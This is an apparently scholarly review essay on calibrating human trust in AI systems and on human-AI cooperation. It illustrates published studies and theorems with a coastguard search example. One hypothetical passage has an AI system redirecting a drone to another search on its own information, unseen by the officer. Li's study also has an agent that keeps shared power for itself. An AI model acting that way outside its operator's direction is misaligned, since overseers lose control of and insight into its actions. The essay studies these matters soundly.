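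Gor and colleagues' quiz teams outperformed both the players alone and the agents alone. In 5.5% of cases, the teams reached a correct answer that neither the players nor the agents had given at first, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. But the setting favoured the teams. The organisers had chosen questions on which people and AI systems had different weaknesses, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

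Jain and colleagues achieved complementary performance on a task where the AI system was more accurate overall. Across 1,918 sentences, the system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several workers. The researchers accepted the system's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to the workers, whose majority verdict was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the system. This division raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the workers quotations raised it to 91.3%.

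The first of those gains did not require workers to adjust their trust, because the researchers used the confidence scores to decide who should judge each sentence. A coastguard could do the same by letting the system classify the images for which its confidence is high and sending the rest to the officer. This depends on accurate scores, because nobody would check an image that the system had misjudged with high confidence.

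In a study of language-model agents, He and colleagues also found better results without better-calibrated trust. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent drafted a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could change the plan, step in while the agent was working, or both.

Taking part let people repair poor plans and correct mistakes, which could improve the result, but it did not make their trust in the result better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. An officer who edits an agent's search plan might improve it and still be no better at judging whether it will work.

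### Which interventions change what

The table sets out the effects with the best support. Where experiments disagree, it gives both results.

| Intervention | Trust | Reliance | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Rises with a high figure | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Better if the system is far more accurate than the person |
| Specific limitations | Better matched to individual cases | Not tested | Not tested |
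| Confidence in each case | Better calibrated among pilots; unchanged in other studies | Follows the score in some studies | Better among pilots; mostly unchanged elsewhere |
| Reasons and verdicts | No consistent improvement in calibration | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Little change, or worse |
| Evidence without a verdict | Not tested | Helps when the system is right, without harm when it is wrong | Better until people gain practice |
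| Feedback on results | Falls after errors | Follows the system's record | Should improve if past accuracy predicts future accuracy |
| Deciding first | No clear effect | Less overreliance | Mixed |
| Dividing cases by confidence | Not needed | Set by the organisation | Better in fact-checking |
| Taking part in an agent's work | No better calibrated | People correct some errors | Better on some tasks, worse on others |

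For the officer who relies on the system in the wrong conditions, the most promising first step is to explain that the system does badly in breaking waves, and then to tell the officer what the lifeboats find. But if the officer does no better than the system in those conditions, even perfectly calibrated trust will not help find more boats.

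## Why calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result

An officer could know exactly how accurate the AI system is in every kind of weather and still get a poor result, even if nobody's goals conflict. The officer and the system may fail on the same images. Sorting images may take time that the officer needs for something else. The officer may know things that the system's confidence scores do not reflect. Some decisions have no right answer to calibrate against. Chiou and Lee made the arguments about shared failures and the officer's time in 2021, and computer scientists have proved several theorems about knowledge that the person has and the system lacks. The argument about decisions with no right answer is the most far-reaching and the hardest to test. All four arguments show only that calibration is insufficient, so it may still be useful.

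### Shared errors

Suppose the officer and the system each classify 80% of images correctly. If they fail on the same images, they always give the same answer, so the officer will be right 80% of the time however often they follow the system. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of images (0.2 × 0.2), so an officer who settled every disagreement correctly would be right 96% of the time.

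Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this formula for the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Highest possible accuracy |
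|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

An officer who can't tell whether their own answer or the system's is right, and so guesses whenever the two differ, is 80% accurate in every row. Knowing when to trust the system therefore raises accuracy by up to 16 percentage points if the errors are independent, but doesn't raise it at all if they are identical.

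Chiou and Lee made a similar point about performance across different kinds of case, writing that "trust calibration does not matter" when the person's and the automation's performance are highly correlated. The National Academies committee quotes this passage. The claim is too strong even for the experiment they cited, Zhang and colleagues' census study. A worker who wrongly thought they were better than the model, and ignored it, would have been right 65% of the time instead of 75%. Adjusting trust from case to case didn't matter, though, because the model was the better choice at every level of its confidence.

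People and language models seem to share many errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also show that shared errors do more harm when the person is unsure how good the AI is. Say the officer estimates how many miles a boat has drifted, and can adjust the estimate after seeing the system's. If the officer knows how both sets of estimates relate to the truth, any new information in the system's estimate can help. But a new system may have no track record, and the officer may know only that its estimates have at least some relation to the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated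 or negatively correlated, there is still a cautious adjustment that is sure to improve the officer's estimates on average. If they are positively correlated, such an adjustment exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the officer's estimates that is error)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the officer thinks possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the system's estimates and the truth. If half the variance in the officer's estimates is error, γ has to be less than half of δ. For an excellent officer, whose estimates contain little error, even a slight overlap in errors can remove the guarantee.

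Teams can also fall short when people and AI make different errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared AI with committees of people on 3,957 items from eight datasets of safety-related tasks. The AI was right on 65.3% of the items. The committees were right on another 12.7%, so someone who always knew which to follow would have scored 78.0%. People could therefore have corrected more than a third of the AI's errors. None of the methods tested achieved this gain consistently, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of its errors than people without it.

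Training an AI system to do well where people do badly is one possible remedy, but Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that it can backfire, because people lose trust in a system that contradicts them when they feel confident. In their model, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they accept the system's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with their confident answers.

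Suppose the officer is right on 60% of the images they are unsure about. An ordinary system is right on 85% of these images and agrees with 95% of the officer's confident answers, so the officer accepts 95% of its advice and gets about 84% of these images right. A specialised system is right on 95% of the same images but agrees with only 60% of the officer's confident answers, so the officer accepts 60% of its advice and gets 81% right. The specialised system produces a worse result even though it is more accurate on the images the officer is unsure about.

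Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to help where they are not. In tests based on data about real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model. But people as modeled here never correct their confident mistakes, and they gain trust in the system because it agrees with them, which is weak evidence of how good it is. The method may therefore improve decisions by making trust less well calibrated.

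### Attention

Suppose the officer classifies 90% of images correctly by hand, but then handles only 70% of the radio traffic properly. If the officer leaves the images to the system, it classifies 85% of them correctly, and the officer handles 90% of the radio traffic properly. With equal weight on the two jobs, average performance rises from 80% to 87.5%, so the officer should rely on the system even though it is worse at classifying images.

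Chiou and Lee's second argument, which the National Academies committee also quotes, is that relying on automation that performs worse than a person can be appropriate if it frees the person for something more important. The officer in the example has no false beliefs about the system. It would be a mistake to compare 85% with 90% and conclude that the images should be sorted by hand. A researcher who measured only how accurately the images were sorted would make the same mistake, and might conclude that the officer overtrusts the system. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiments faced this kind of trade-off, since checking more alarms left them less time for arithmetic.

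The right choice depends on how much each job matters. If images make up a share w of the total value, leaving them to the system loses 5w points and gains 20(1 − w), so it is the better choice as long as w is below 80%. Above that, the officer should go back to sorting by hand.

The result also depends on knowing how good the system is. With equal weights, the officer gains nothing if the system's accuracy is 70%, and loses if it is lower. If the officer believes the system is 85% accurate but it is really 60%, average performance falls from 80% to 75%. Calibrated trust is still necessary here, but the officer also needs to know what their time is worth elsewhere, which they can't learn from any display of the system's confidence.

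Complementary performance, the usual test of whether people and AI do better together, has the same limitation. The officer who hands over the images fails this test, because 85% is below the 90% the officer could have achieved alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a team can also pass by a negligible margin while putting a lot of effort into monitoring and deliberation. They recommend weighing any gain in accuracy against what it takes to achieve.

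### What the officer knows and the system does not

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. For example, of the images it gives an 80% chance of containing a boat, 80% do. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead a sensible person who has information of their own.

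Suppose the officer has heard on the radio that some large race buoys have come adrift. The system has no access to the radio and gives high scores to anything with a sharp outline, including the buoys. The officer recognises most sharply outlined boats straight away. When the officer is unsure about a sharply outlined object, it is often because the object looks like one of the buoys. The table shows how many images contain a boat.

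| | System's score is 60% | System's score is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer is confident it's a boat | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 75 (96%) |
| Officer is unsure | 44 of 80 (55%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| **All images** | **60 of 100** | **80 of 100** |

The system's scores are perfectly calibrated overall. The officer's confidence is informative too, since 93% of the images they are confident about contain a boat, compared with 50% of the others. But when the officer is unsure, images with higher system scores are less likely to contain a boat.

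If both kinds of error are equally bad, the officer should respond to everything except the 25 high-scoring images they are unsure about. This gives the right decision on 149 of the 200 images. However, a reasonable person would normally become more willing to respond as their own confidence or the system's rises. An officer who follows that principle can get at most 141 right, by responding only when they are confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, but not that they are common.

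They propose calibrating the system separately for each level of the person's confidence. When the officer was unsure, the system would show 55% for the first group of images and 32% for the second, and the officer could safely treat a higher number as a better reason to respond. The officer would have to report their own confidence before seeing the score.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records with help from AI models. People generally raised their confidence more when the model's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand. They did better with the model's help than without it in all four tasks, but they outperformed the model only on the city photographs, the task where its scores came closest to fitting people's own confidence. But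 the four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers caution that nobody had yet tested whether better-fitting scores improve decisions within a single task.

Suppose instead that the officer and the system both give calibrated probabilities, and the coastguard goes with whichever is more confident. This rule can do worse than either of them alone:

| Officer's estimate | System's estimate | Images | Images with a boat | Answer under the rule |
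|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | Boat |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 | Boat |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 | Boat |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 | No boat |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 images that each rates at 90%, 90 contain a boat, and of the 100 that each rates at 40%, 40 do. Working alone, each would be right on 150 of the 200 images. The rule gets only 140 right because the more confident party is wrong whenever they disagree, which neither could have known from their own record.

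In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that nearly every fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, including averaging and majority vote, can do worse than the least accurate party. A rule that never does so must essentially always follow the same party, switching only when another party is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the 95% may not hold in the cases where the others disagree.

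The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible situations, so it does not show that combining judgements usually fails. It also assumes that the rule uses only the probabilities. Peng and colleagues note that successful methods also rely on either independent errors or data on how the parties' errors are related. In the example, a record of past disagreements would soon show that "no boat" was always right in those cases, and using that record would raise the score to 160. The exception for certainty suggests another approach, in which the system decides and the officer overrides only obvious mistakes. This is safe only if the officer is never wrong when certain.

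*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains theorems about two ways of taking the final choice away from the officer. In one, a formula merges the officer's answer with the system's. In the other, software decides which of them should judge each image. The theorems assume that the officer and the system are both calibrated on average within some grouping of the cases, and that the officer gives only an answer, not a probability.

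Merging loses some of what the person knows. Suppose the officer answers "boat" for two images but thinks one is 95% likely to be a boat and the other 60%. If the system gives both images the same score, the formula has identical inputs and must give both the same probability, which will be too low for one or too high for the other. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible formula has this weakness unless the system's scores already separate the two kinds of image.

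One existing method of merging a person's answer with a system's can also count the same evidence twice, because it assumes the two answers are independent once the truth is known. If the system already makes perfect use of everything the person can see, adding the person's answer distorts a probability that was already right. In a test with real people's classifications of photographs, the best-calibrated model never produced the best merged predictions. Better calibration of the model did improve the merged predictions in a simulation where a simulated person used only patient records and the model used only skin images. This method therefore benefits when the person and the system each have information the other lacks.

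Software that divides work between a person and a model gets the best results only if it can identify the cases where the person is better. It may not be able to do this when the person has information it lacks. Suppose the model is right on 80% of images of choppy water. An officer is right on 95% of them after a helpful radio report, which comes half the time, and on 60% otherwise. Without access to the radio, the software can use only the officer's average of 77.5%, so it gives every image to the model and gets 80% right. Giving the officer only the images with a helpful radio report, and the model the rest, would get 87.5% right.

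If the software had enough information to choose perfectly, it might not need the officer. But an imperfect division of work can still help. Jain and colleagues improved fact-checking by sending people the sentences the AI was least confident about. The theorems also treat the person and the model as fixed, whereas a real officer could tell the software about the radio report.

### Decisions without a right answer

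In all of these examples, each image either contains a boat or doesn't, and the officer knows the options. Benk and Sokol object to calibration as a general goal because it depends on assumptions like these.

The argument uses a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. They may not know the probabilities, but could in principle find them out. In a large world, some of the options or consequences are unknown and may be unknowable. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory of maximising expected utility, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

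Classifying an image is a small-world problem, while deciding whether to suspend a search at midnight is much closer to a large-world one. The officer has to consider the chance that someone is still alive, the danger to an exhausted lifeboat crew and the possibility of another emergency before morning. Suppose the officer asks a language model, and it recommends suspending the search.

Calibrating trust in this advice would require a correct answer to compare it with, and there may not be one, even afterwards. If a fishing boat picks up a survivor at dawn, that doesn't mean the coastguard should have risked the crew's lives overnight. Ferrario and colleagues raise the related problem that researchers can calculate complementary performance only afterwards, from cases with known answers. They suggest treating a good record as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI system are reliable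 together, alongside others such as whether their performance holds up when the software changes.

Calibration also requires a stable standard for judging the AI's advice. People often work out what they want while making a decision, and an AI system can influence what they come to want. After discussing the search with the model, the officer might care more about the crew's safety, and so judge the advice by a standard that the advice helped to create.

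Finally, calibration takes the problem as fixed. An officer who considers only whether to accept the recommendation may never think to ask passing merchant ships to keep a lookout. Benk and Sokol distinguish between making a choice, deciding how to make it, and working out what the goals and options are. Trusting an AI system's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way of making a choice. The officer could instead follow a standing rule, or take a small step such as suspending the search for an hour and then reviewing that decision. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help with these wider questions as well as recommend an answer.

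One reply is that researchers need to describe the decision better, so that the score includes the crew's safety if it matters. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework and Hullman and colleagues' standard for experiments both require a fully specified problem.

Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only because someone has already settled what the problem is, and that doing so is the hard part of a large-world decision. They also object that Hullman and colleagues' standard would exclude the decisions of most interest, because researchers studying those decisions could describe what people do but not judge whether they did it well.

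The reply works better against Benk and Sokol's main example. A hiker at a fork in a foggy trail asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. Lee and See's account of trust, however, includes knowing what a system is for. A hiker who understood that the tool compared only distances would not have trusted it to find the safer path. The example counts against studies that measure only whether people accept correct advice, but much less against calibrated trust as Lee and See described it.

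The midnight search is harder to handle this way. A coastguard could assign values to the crew's safety and to the chance of a rescue, but the framework can't determine what those values should be or identify options the coastguard has overlooked. Benk and Sokol seem right that calibration does not help with this. They have not shown that their alternative leads to better decisions, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to judge a decision by how someone made it. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully the hiker made it.

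Trust still matters under this argument, because even an open decision usually depends on some questions that have right answers. Before suspending the search, the officer needs to know how far the boat has probably drifted and whether the shape in the last photograph was a hull. If the officer trusts the system too much or too little on those points, they may give up while there is still a good chance of finding someone, or send a tired crew to the wrong stretch of water.

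## The case for cooperation as a goal, and the dispute over AI teammates

So far, everyone in the coastguard example has wanted the same thing. Now suppose that in the middle of the officer's search, the neighbouring station asks to borrow a drone to look for a missing kayaker. The officer may know how well the AI system recognises boats, but that isn't enough to decide whether to lend the drone, or to predict whether the neighbouring station would do the same in return.

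Chiou and Lee (2021) argue in *Trusting Automation* that research on trust has neglected this kind of problem. Their points about shared errors and the officer's time hold even with a single agreed goal, but their broader argument concerns goals that shift and conflict.

### From reliance to results for the whole system

In supervisory control, a person sets the goal and the machine pursues it. Researchers who study this arrangement mostly want to know whether people use the machine when they should, so they treat trust as a cause of reliance and compliance. Chiou and Lee think two trends have made that approach too narrow. Automation can do more without a supervisor, and organisations have become less hierarchical, so people have to settle more questions with their peers. If two parties have some discretion and need the same resources, their goals can conflict even when they work for the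 same organisation. The organisation can then get a poor result even if each party uses its own equipment perfectly.

Chiou and Lee therefore want researchers to study cooperation and resilience (how well the whole system copes with surprises) as well as reliance. They think the goal should be to help people and automation keep adapting to each other, rather than to maximise trust or even to calibrate it.

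John Lee also co-wrote the 2004 model, so the critique partly revises his own work. Lee and See treated trust in a machine as one-way, whereas the 2021 paper deals with automation that responds to the people it works with.

An example from hospitals shows why a whole system's results can differ from those of its parts. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016), a doctoral dissertation that Lee supervised, describes research on how emergency departments deal with other hospital units. A unit that expects a rush may borrow staff early, whatever the effect on others, or keep to itself because arranging exchanges takes time. It may also pool staff with other units, which gives the hospital more to draw on when something unexpected happens. A researcher who studied only how well each unit used its own equipment would miss how these choices affect the hospital as a whole.

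Chapter 7 of the National Academies report makes the same case for the US military. The committee worked for the 711th Human Performance Wing of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024, *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*). The main setting is multi-domain operations, where land, sea and air forces have to share information and make decisions quickly. A squadron leader may have authority over decisions on the ground, but new information can bring the wider strategy into conflict with what another unit is trying to do.

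The committee thinks people may distrust an AI system in such a setting even though it performs well, because it acts on information they don't have. The same could happen at the coastguard if the system moves a drone to the neighbouring search because the chance of finding someone alive is higher there. The officer, who doesn't know about the other search, sees the drone leave mid-sweep and may take this for a fault.

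The committee recommends six lines of research on trust:

1. How situations and goals affect it.
2. How it depends on people and AI systems being able to direct each other.
3. Cooperation as a way to measure it.
4. Distrust as something separate from low trust.
5. Mathematical models of how trust changes over time.
6. How trust develops in networks of people and AI systems.

The committee accepts that reliance and compliance, the focus of the older research, may be the right things to measure when an AI system has a narrow, well-defined job. It presents much of the chapter as its own judgement rather than as experimental results. The chapter repeatedly quotes Chiou and Lee, so the two works are not independent evidence for the same conclusion.

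### Two tables for the coastguard

Chiou and Lee analyse conflicts between goals mainly with the situation structure, a table that shows each party's choices and how each party's outcome depends on what the other does. The idea comes from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978.

Suppose a boat is missing in one of two sectors of sea. The officer has to choose a sector for the lifeboat to search, and an AI system has to choose one for the drones. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for the officer and the second is how good it is for the system.

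| | Drones go north | Drones go south |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifeboat goes north** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Lifeboat goes south** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

The AI system's numbers in the table represent how well each outcome meets the objective its owner gave it, so the table makes sense even if the system doesn't care about the outcome. The coastguard told this system to find the missing boat, which is also what the officer wants, so the two numbers in each cell are the same.

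This is a coordination problem. Both parties do well if they choose different sectors, and neither gains by misleading the other. If both choose at random, the average outcome is 2. An officer who can predict the system's choice 95% of the time gets 2.9 on average (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1). A standing rule that the drones always go north would raise this to 3.

Suppose instead that the two stations share a fleet of drones. The officer allocates half of the flying time, and the neighbouring station's AI system allocates the other half. Each can lend time when the other station is busier, or keep it.

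| | Neighbour's system lends | Neighbour's system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer lends** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Officer keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The neighbouring station told its system to find people in its own waters, so the system's numbers cover only those searches. If the system lends, the officer gets 4 by keeping and 3 by lending. If the system keeps, the officer gets 1 by keeping and 0 by lending. Keeping is better for the officer either way, and the same is true for the system. But if both keep, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both lent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory and the one Chiou uses to illustrate cooperation.

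The officer can't tell from the system's accuracy whether it will lend a drone when one is needed. Accuracy affects how much good a borrowed drone would do in the neighbour's waters, which is probably a lot if the system finds 95% of boats and less if it finds 65%.

On a single night, even a perfectly calibrated expectation of whether the system will lend gives a self-interested officer no reason to lend. If the officer knows the chance is exactly 90%, lending is worth 2.7 on average (0.9 × 3) and keeping is worth 3.7 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1). If the chance is 10%, lending is worth 0.3 and keeping 1.3. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases.

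An officer who valued both stations' searches equally would lend regardless, because lending costs one station 1 and gains the other 3.

Trust starts to matter if the stations will deal with each other again. Lending leaves the officer worse off by 1 tonight, while borrowing on a later night is worth 3, so lending is worthwhile if it raises the chance of borrowing later by more than a third. Chiou cites Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 work on repeated exchanges, in which the most successful long-term strategy was to cooperate first and then copy the other party's last move. The officer needs to know whether the neighbour's system responds to generosity, and its record of finding boats does not show this.

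This supports Chiou and Lee's criticism of how researchers have studied trust, but is less damaging to the idea of calibration. Lee and See's account of trust already covers a system's purpose as well as its performance. An officer could be wrong about whether the neighbour's system returns favours, and so trust it too much or too little. But most experiments have measured only whether people know how often a system is right.

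Chiou and Lee also say that trust directly affects the immediate outcome in cooperation problems, while its benefits in coordination problems are more interpersonal. The two tables do not fit this distinction neatly. Being able to predict the system improves the choice of sector right away. In the lending problem, trust does not change the officer's best choice on a single night, though it would matter to an officer willing to lend only to a station that also lends.

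Real decisions rarely come with numbers, and Chiou acknowledges that the tables leave out a great deal. The committee recommends field studies to find out which kinds of situation people and AI systems face. The tables could then help explain why experiments on trust have produced conflicting results, since researchers may have unknowingly put people in different situations.

### Helping at a cost

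The officer can learn about the neighbour's system by watching what it does when helping requires a sacrifice. The committee calls this a strain test, citing 2007 work by the psychologist Jeffry Simpson. A team member passes by giving a teammate meaningful help while giving up something of their own, such as time or resources. Passing is known to strengthen trust between people.

A system might lend a drone on a quiet night even if its objective gave no weight to the other station. Lending one during its own station's search, when that station could use the drone itself, is much better evidence that the officer can count on the system.

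A person who gives up something for a colleague probably has some lasting concern for them or for the team. When an AI system gives something up, however, this is evidence about the objective or rule that its owner chose. The neighbouring station could change its system's priorities in a software update, and the officer could then infer nothing from last month's favours. An owner could also design a system to grant small favours and refuse large ones.

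The committee wants researchers to use cooperation as a measure of trust without interfering with people's work. The coastguard could do this fairly easily from its records, by counting how often each station granted a request for a drone while running its own search, and how many people the two stations found between them.

Cooperation, like reliance, is an imperfect measure of trust. Chiou notes, citing Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, that rules can require people to cooperate with someone they do not trust. If the coastguard ordered its officers to grant every request, the records would show perfect cooperation whether or not the officers trusted the people making the requests. Cooperation therefore seems more useful as a direct measure of how well a team is working than as a substitute for asking people about trust.

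### Experiments with cooperative and uncooperative agents

Two dissertations from Lee's research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how people respond when an AI agent cooperates more or less.

Chiou built a simulation in which a participant and an automated agent ran neighbouring hospitals. Each assigned patients and staff to rooms and could ask the other for a doctor, nurse or surgeon. In each eight-minute trial, one hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and then the two switched. The cooperative agent granted 50% to 100% of requests, depending on how many patients it had waiting, and asked only for staff the participant had available. The less cooperative agent granted 0% to 50% and asked whenever it was short of staff.

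In the first experiment, 36 people worked with both agents. They accepted 35.8% of the cooperative agent's requests for staff they had available, compared with 23% of the other agent's. The two hospitals together also treated slightly more patients when people worked with the cooperative agent. Joint results were also better with the cooperative agent in a second experiment, in which another 36 people had their busy period first.

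People therefore seem to return an agent's cooperation to some extent. The joint results are weaker evidence, because an agent that shares more staff can raise the total even if the person does nothing differently. There was also little conflict between goals, since participants were told to treat as many patients as possible and a graph after each trial emphasised the total for both hospitals. Chiou lists cooperation under conflicting goals as a subject for future research.

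In a further experiment with 50 people, each side could send staff without waiting for a request. The two hospitals together treated an average of 36.0 patients, up from 32.6 in the comparable earlier trials. Chiou cautions that other features had changed too, including how quickly the agent acted.

The same experiment showed that counting returned favours can be a misleading measure of cooperation. People sent the less cooperative agent 13% to 18% more staff than it had sent them, compared with 5% to 6% more for the cooperative agent. By that measure, they cooperated more with the less cooperative agent. But they sent it many of those staff when they were busy themselves. When an agent was busy and they were not, they gave more useful help if it was the cooperative one.

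Participants also did not seem to notice how considerate the cooperative agent was, probably because they were too occupied with their own hospital. Some said afterwards that it behaved much as they did, although it took more account of what its partner needed at that moment. If a coastguard officer does not know that the neighbour's system gave up a drone it needed, the system will not build any trust by passing the strain test.

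In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, Li (2023) compared a failure to cooperate with a failure to perform. In an online game, 180 people each worked with an AI agent to explore Mars over 15 rounds. In every round, the participant could send some power to the agent, which was supposed to double it. The participant and the agent then each divided their power between their own rover and a joint one. The joint rover paid out only if their total contributions reached 200 units by the end.

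The agent did everything right for the first five rounds and failed in two of the next five. For half of the participants, it failed to double the power. For the others, it gave the joint rover only 60% of its power and kept the rest for its own rover.

| Agent's failure | Trust before (scale up to 7) | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Did not double the power | 5.96 | 5.78 |
| Kept power for its own rover | 5.95 | 5.41 |

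Trust fell about three times as far when the agent kept power for itself. Participants even rated this agent as less reliable, although it had doubled the power every time. This supports Chiou and Lee's view that trust in a teammate depends on more than performance. But Li did not equalize the team's losses from the two failures, so the larger drop in trust may partly reflect a larger loss.

Participants' behaviour did not follow their trust. Among those who received no apology or explanation, the share of power they gave to the joint rover fell by about 1.4 points out of 10 after the agent failed to double the power, but rose by about 0.4 points after the agent kept power for itself. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), so it may not hold up in another study. If it does, a likely reason is that someone had to make up the shortfall to reach 200 units. A researcher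 who used contributions to measure trust would have concluded that the agent's selfish behaviour made people trust it more.

Li also asked people to predict how much power the agent would give to the joint rover. Their guesses were mostly too low, which means they undertrusted the agent to cooperate. Researchers can therefore test whether trust in an agent's cooperation is calibrated, much as they do for trust in its accuracy.

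### Whether an AI system can be a teammate

Chiou and Lee's argument is easiest to accept if AI systems really can be members of a team. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether they can. McGrath and colleagues summarise a widely used set of criteria from a 2020 review by O'Neill and colleagues. A human-AI team needs at least one person and one autonomous machine agent, working towards a shared objective. They must depend on each other to achieve it and draw on complementary abilities. McGrath and colleagues add that the relationship must last beyond a single exchange, with each side responding to the other over time.

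By these criteria, a system that plans the search with the officer is probably a teammate, but software that only flags boats in photographs is not.

Other definitions are stricter. The review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes teaming as the closest form of collaboration, with some social bonding as well as dependence. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) also treats the social side of human teams as central.

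O'Neill and colleagues' criteria are hard to reconcile with Chiou and Lee's argument. A team has a shared objective by definition, but cooperation is hardest when objectives differ. In the lending problem, the neighbour's system pursues its own station's objective, so it might not count as the officer's teammate. One response is that both stations share the larger aim of saving lives and differ over how to divide the drones. Many human teams also share an aim but disagree about how to divide resources. Another response is to stop using the word "teammate", since a situation structure applies equally well to teammates, strangers and rivals.

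Some researchers would prefer to drop the idea of AI as a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore reject them as team members. A mental model is a person's understanding of a situation and of what others in it are likely to do. Human teams depend heavily on their members having similar mental models. An experienced lifeboat crew, for instance, can work with few words because everyone knows what the others will do next.

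Chiou replies that a machine may not need a humanlike mind to cooperate. It may only need to recognise when a situation calls for trust and cooperation, and researchers can study whether exchanges between person and machine go well without assuming that they understand the task the same way. Richter and Schwabe (2025) likewise argue that AI can count as a team member without humanlike shared understanding. The objection has also lost some force since 2007, because current language models can discuss a plan and infer much of what a person wants from a conversation. But they still have no career, reputation or safety of their own to risk, and such risks are part of what makes a human colleague's sacrifice meaningful.

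The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" may mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make it clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) proposes designs that combine high automation with high human control, so that people can stay in control without reducing automation. For example, the coastguard's drones could fly and search by themselves, while the officer could immediately redirect any of them.

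The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* answers Shneiderman in chapter 2. It says that team members do not have to be human, since military teams have long included birds and other animals. Search dogs and drones worked alongside people after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. The committee's criterion is whether the members have interdependent roles. A soldier may depend on a helmet or a map, but neither can adjust what it does to help the soldier.

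The committee also rejects the idea that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It reports that researchers generally agree a person should be in charge of a human-AI team, partly because people are legally and morally responsible for what they do. In practice, the committee's position is quite close to Shneiderman's.

In 2022 the committee judged that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, but thought the teammate metaphor would give designers something to aim for. AI agents have since become far more capable, so its assessment of their abilities is out of date. The case for the metaphor is harder to assess. Designers could build a system that anticipates an officer's needs and still call it a tool. Experiments could test whether the word "teammate" leads designers to build better systems or leads users to expect too much, but the committee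 cites none that settles the question.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object on moral grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaboration implies two parties of similar status, or at least parties that behave as if their status were similar. AI systems are commercial products that someone designed, so respect for human dignity and openness about what these systems are may require a sharp line between real peers and fake ones.

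Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, adds that the metaphor takes credit away from the workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labour goes into AI systems. Sarkar thinks calling AI a tool is more accurate and fairer.

The committee's point that teams can be unequal only partly answers Evans, Robbins and Bryson. A junior crew member has less authority than an officer but can still refuse a dangerous order, complain about unfair treatment or share the blame for a mistake. An AI system cannot share blame in the same way. If officers think of the system as a colleague, they may feel less responsible for its decisions or fail to ask who set its objectives.

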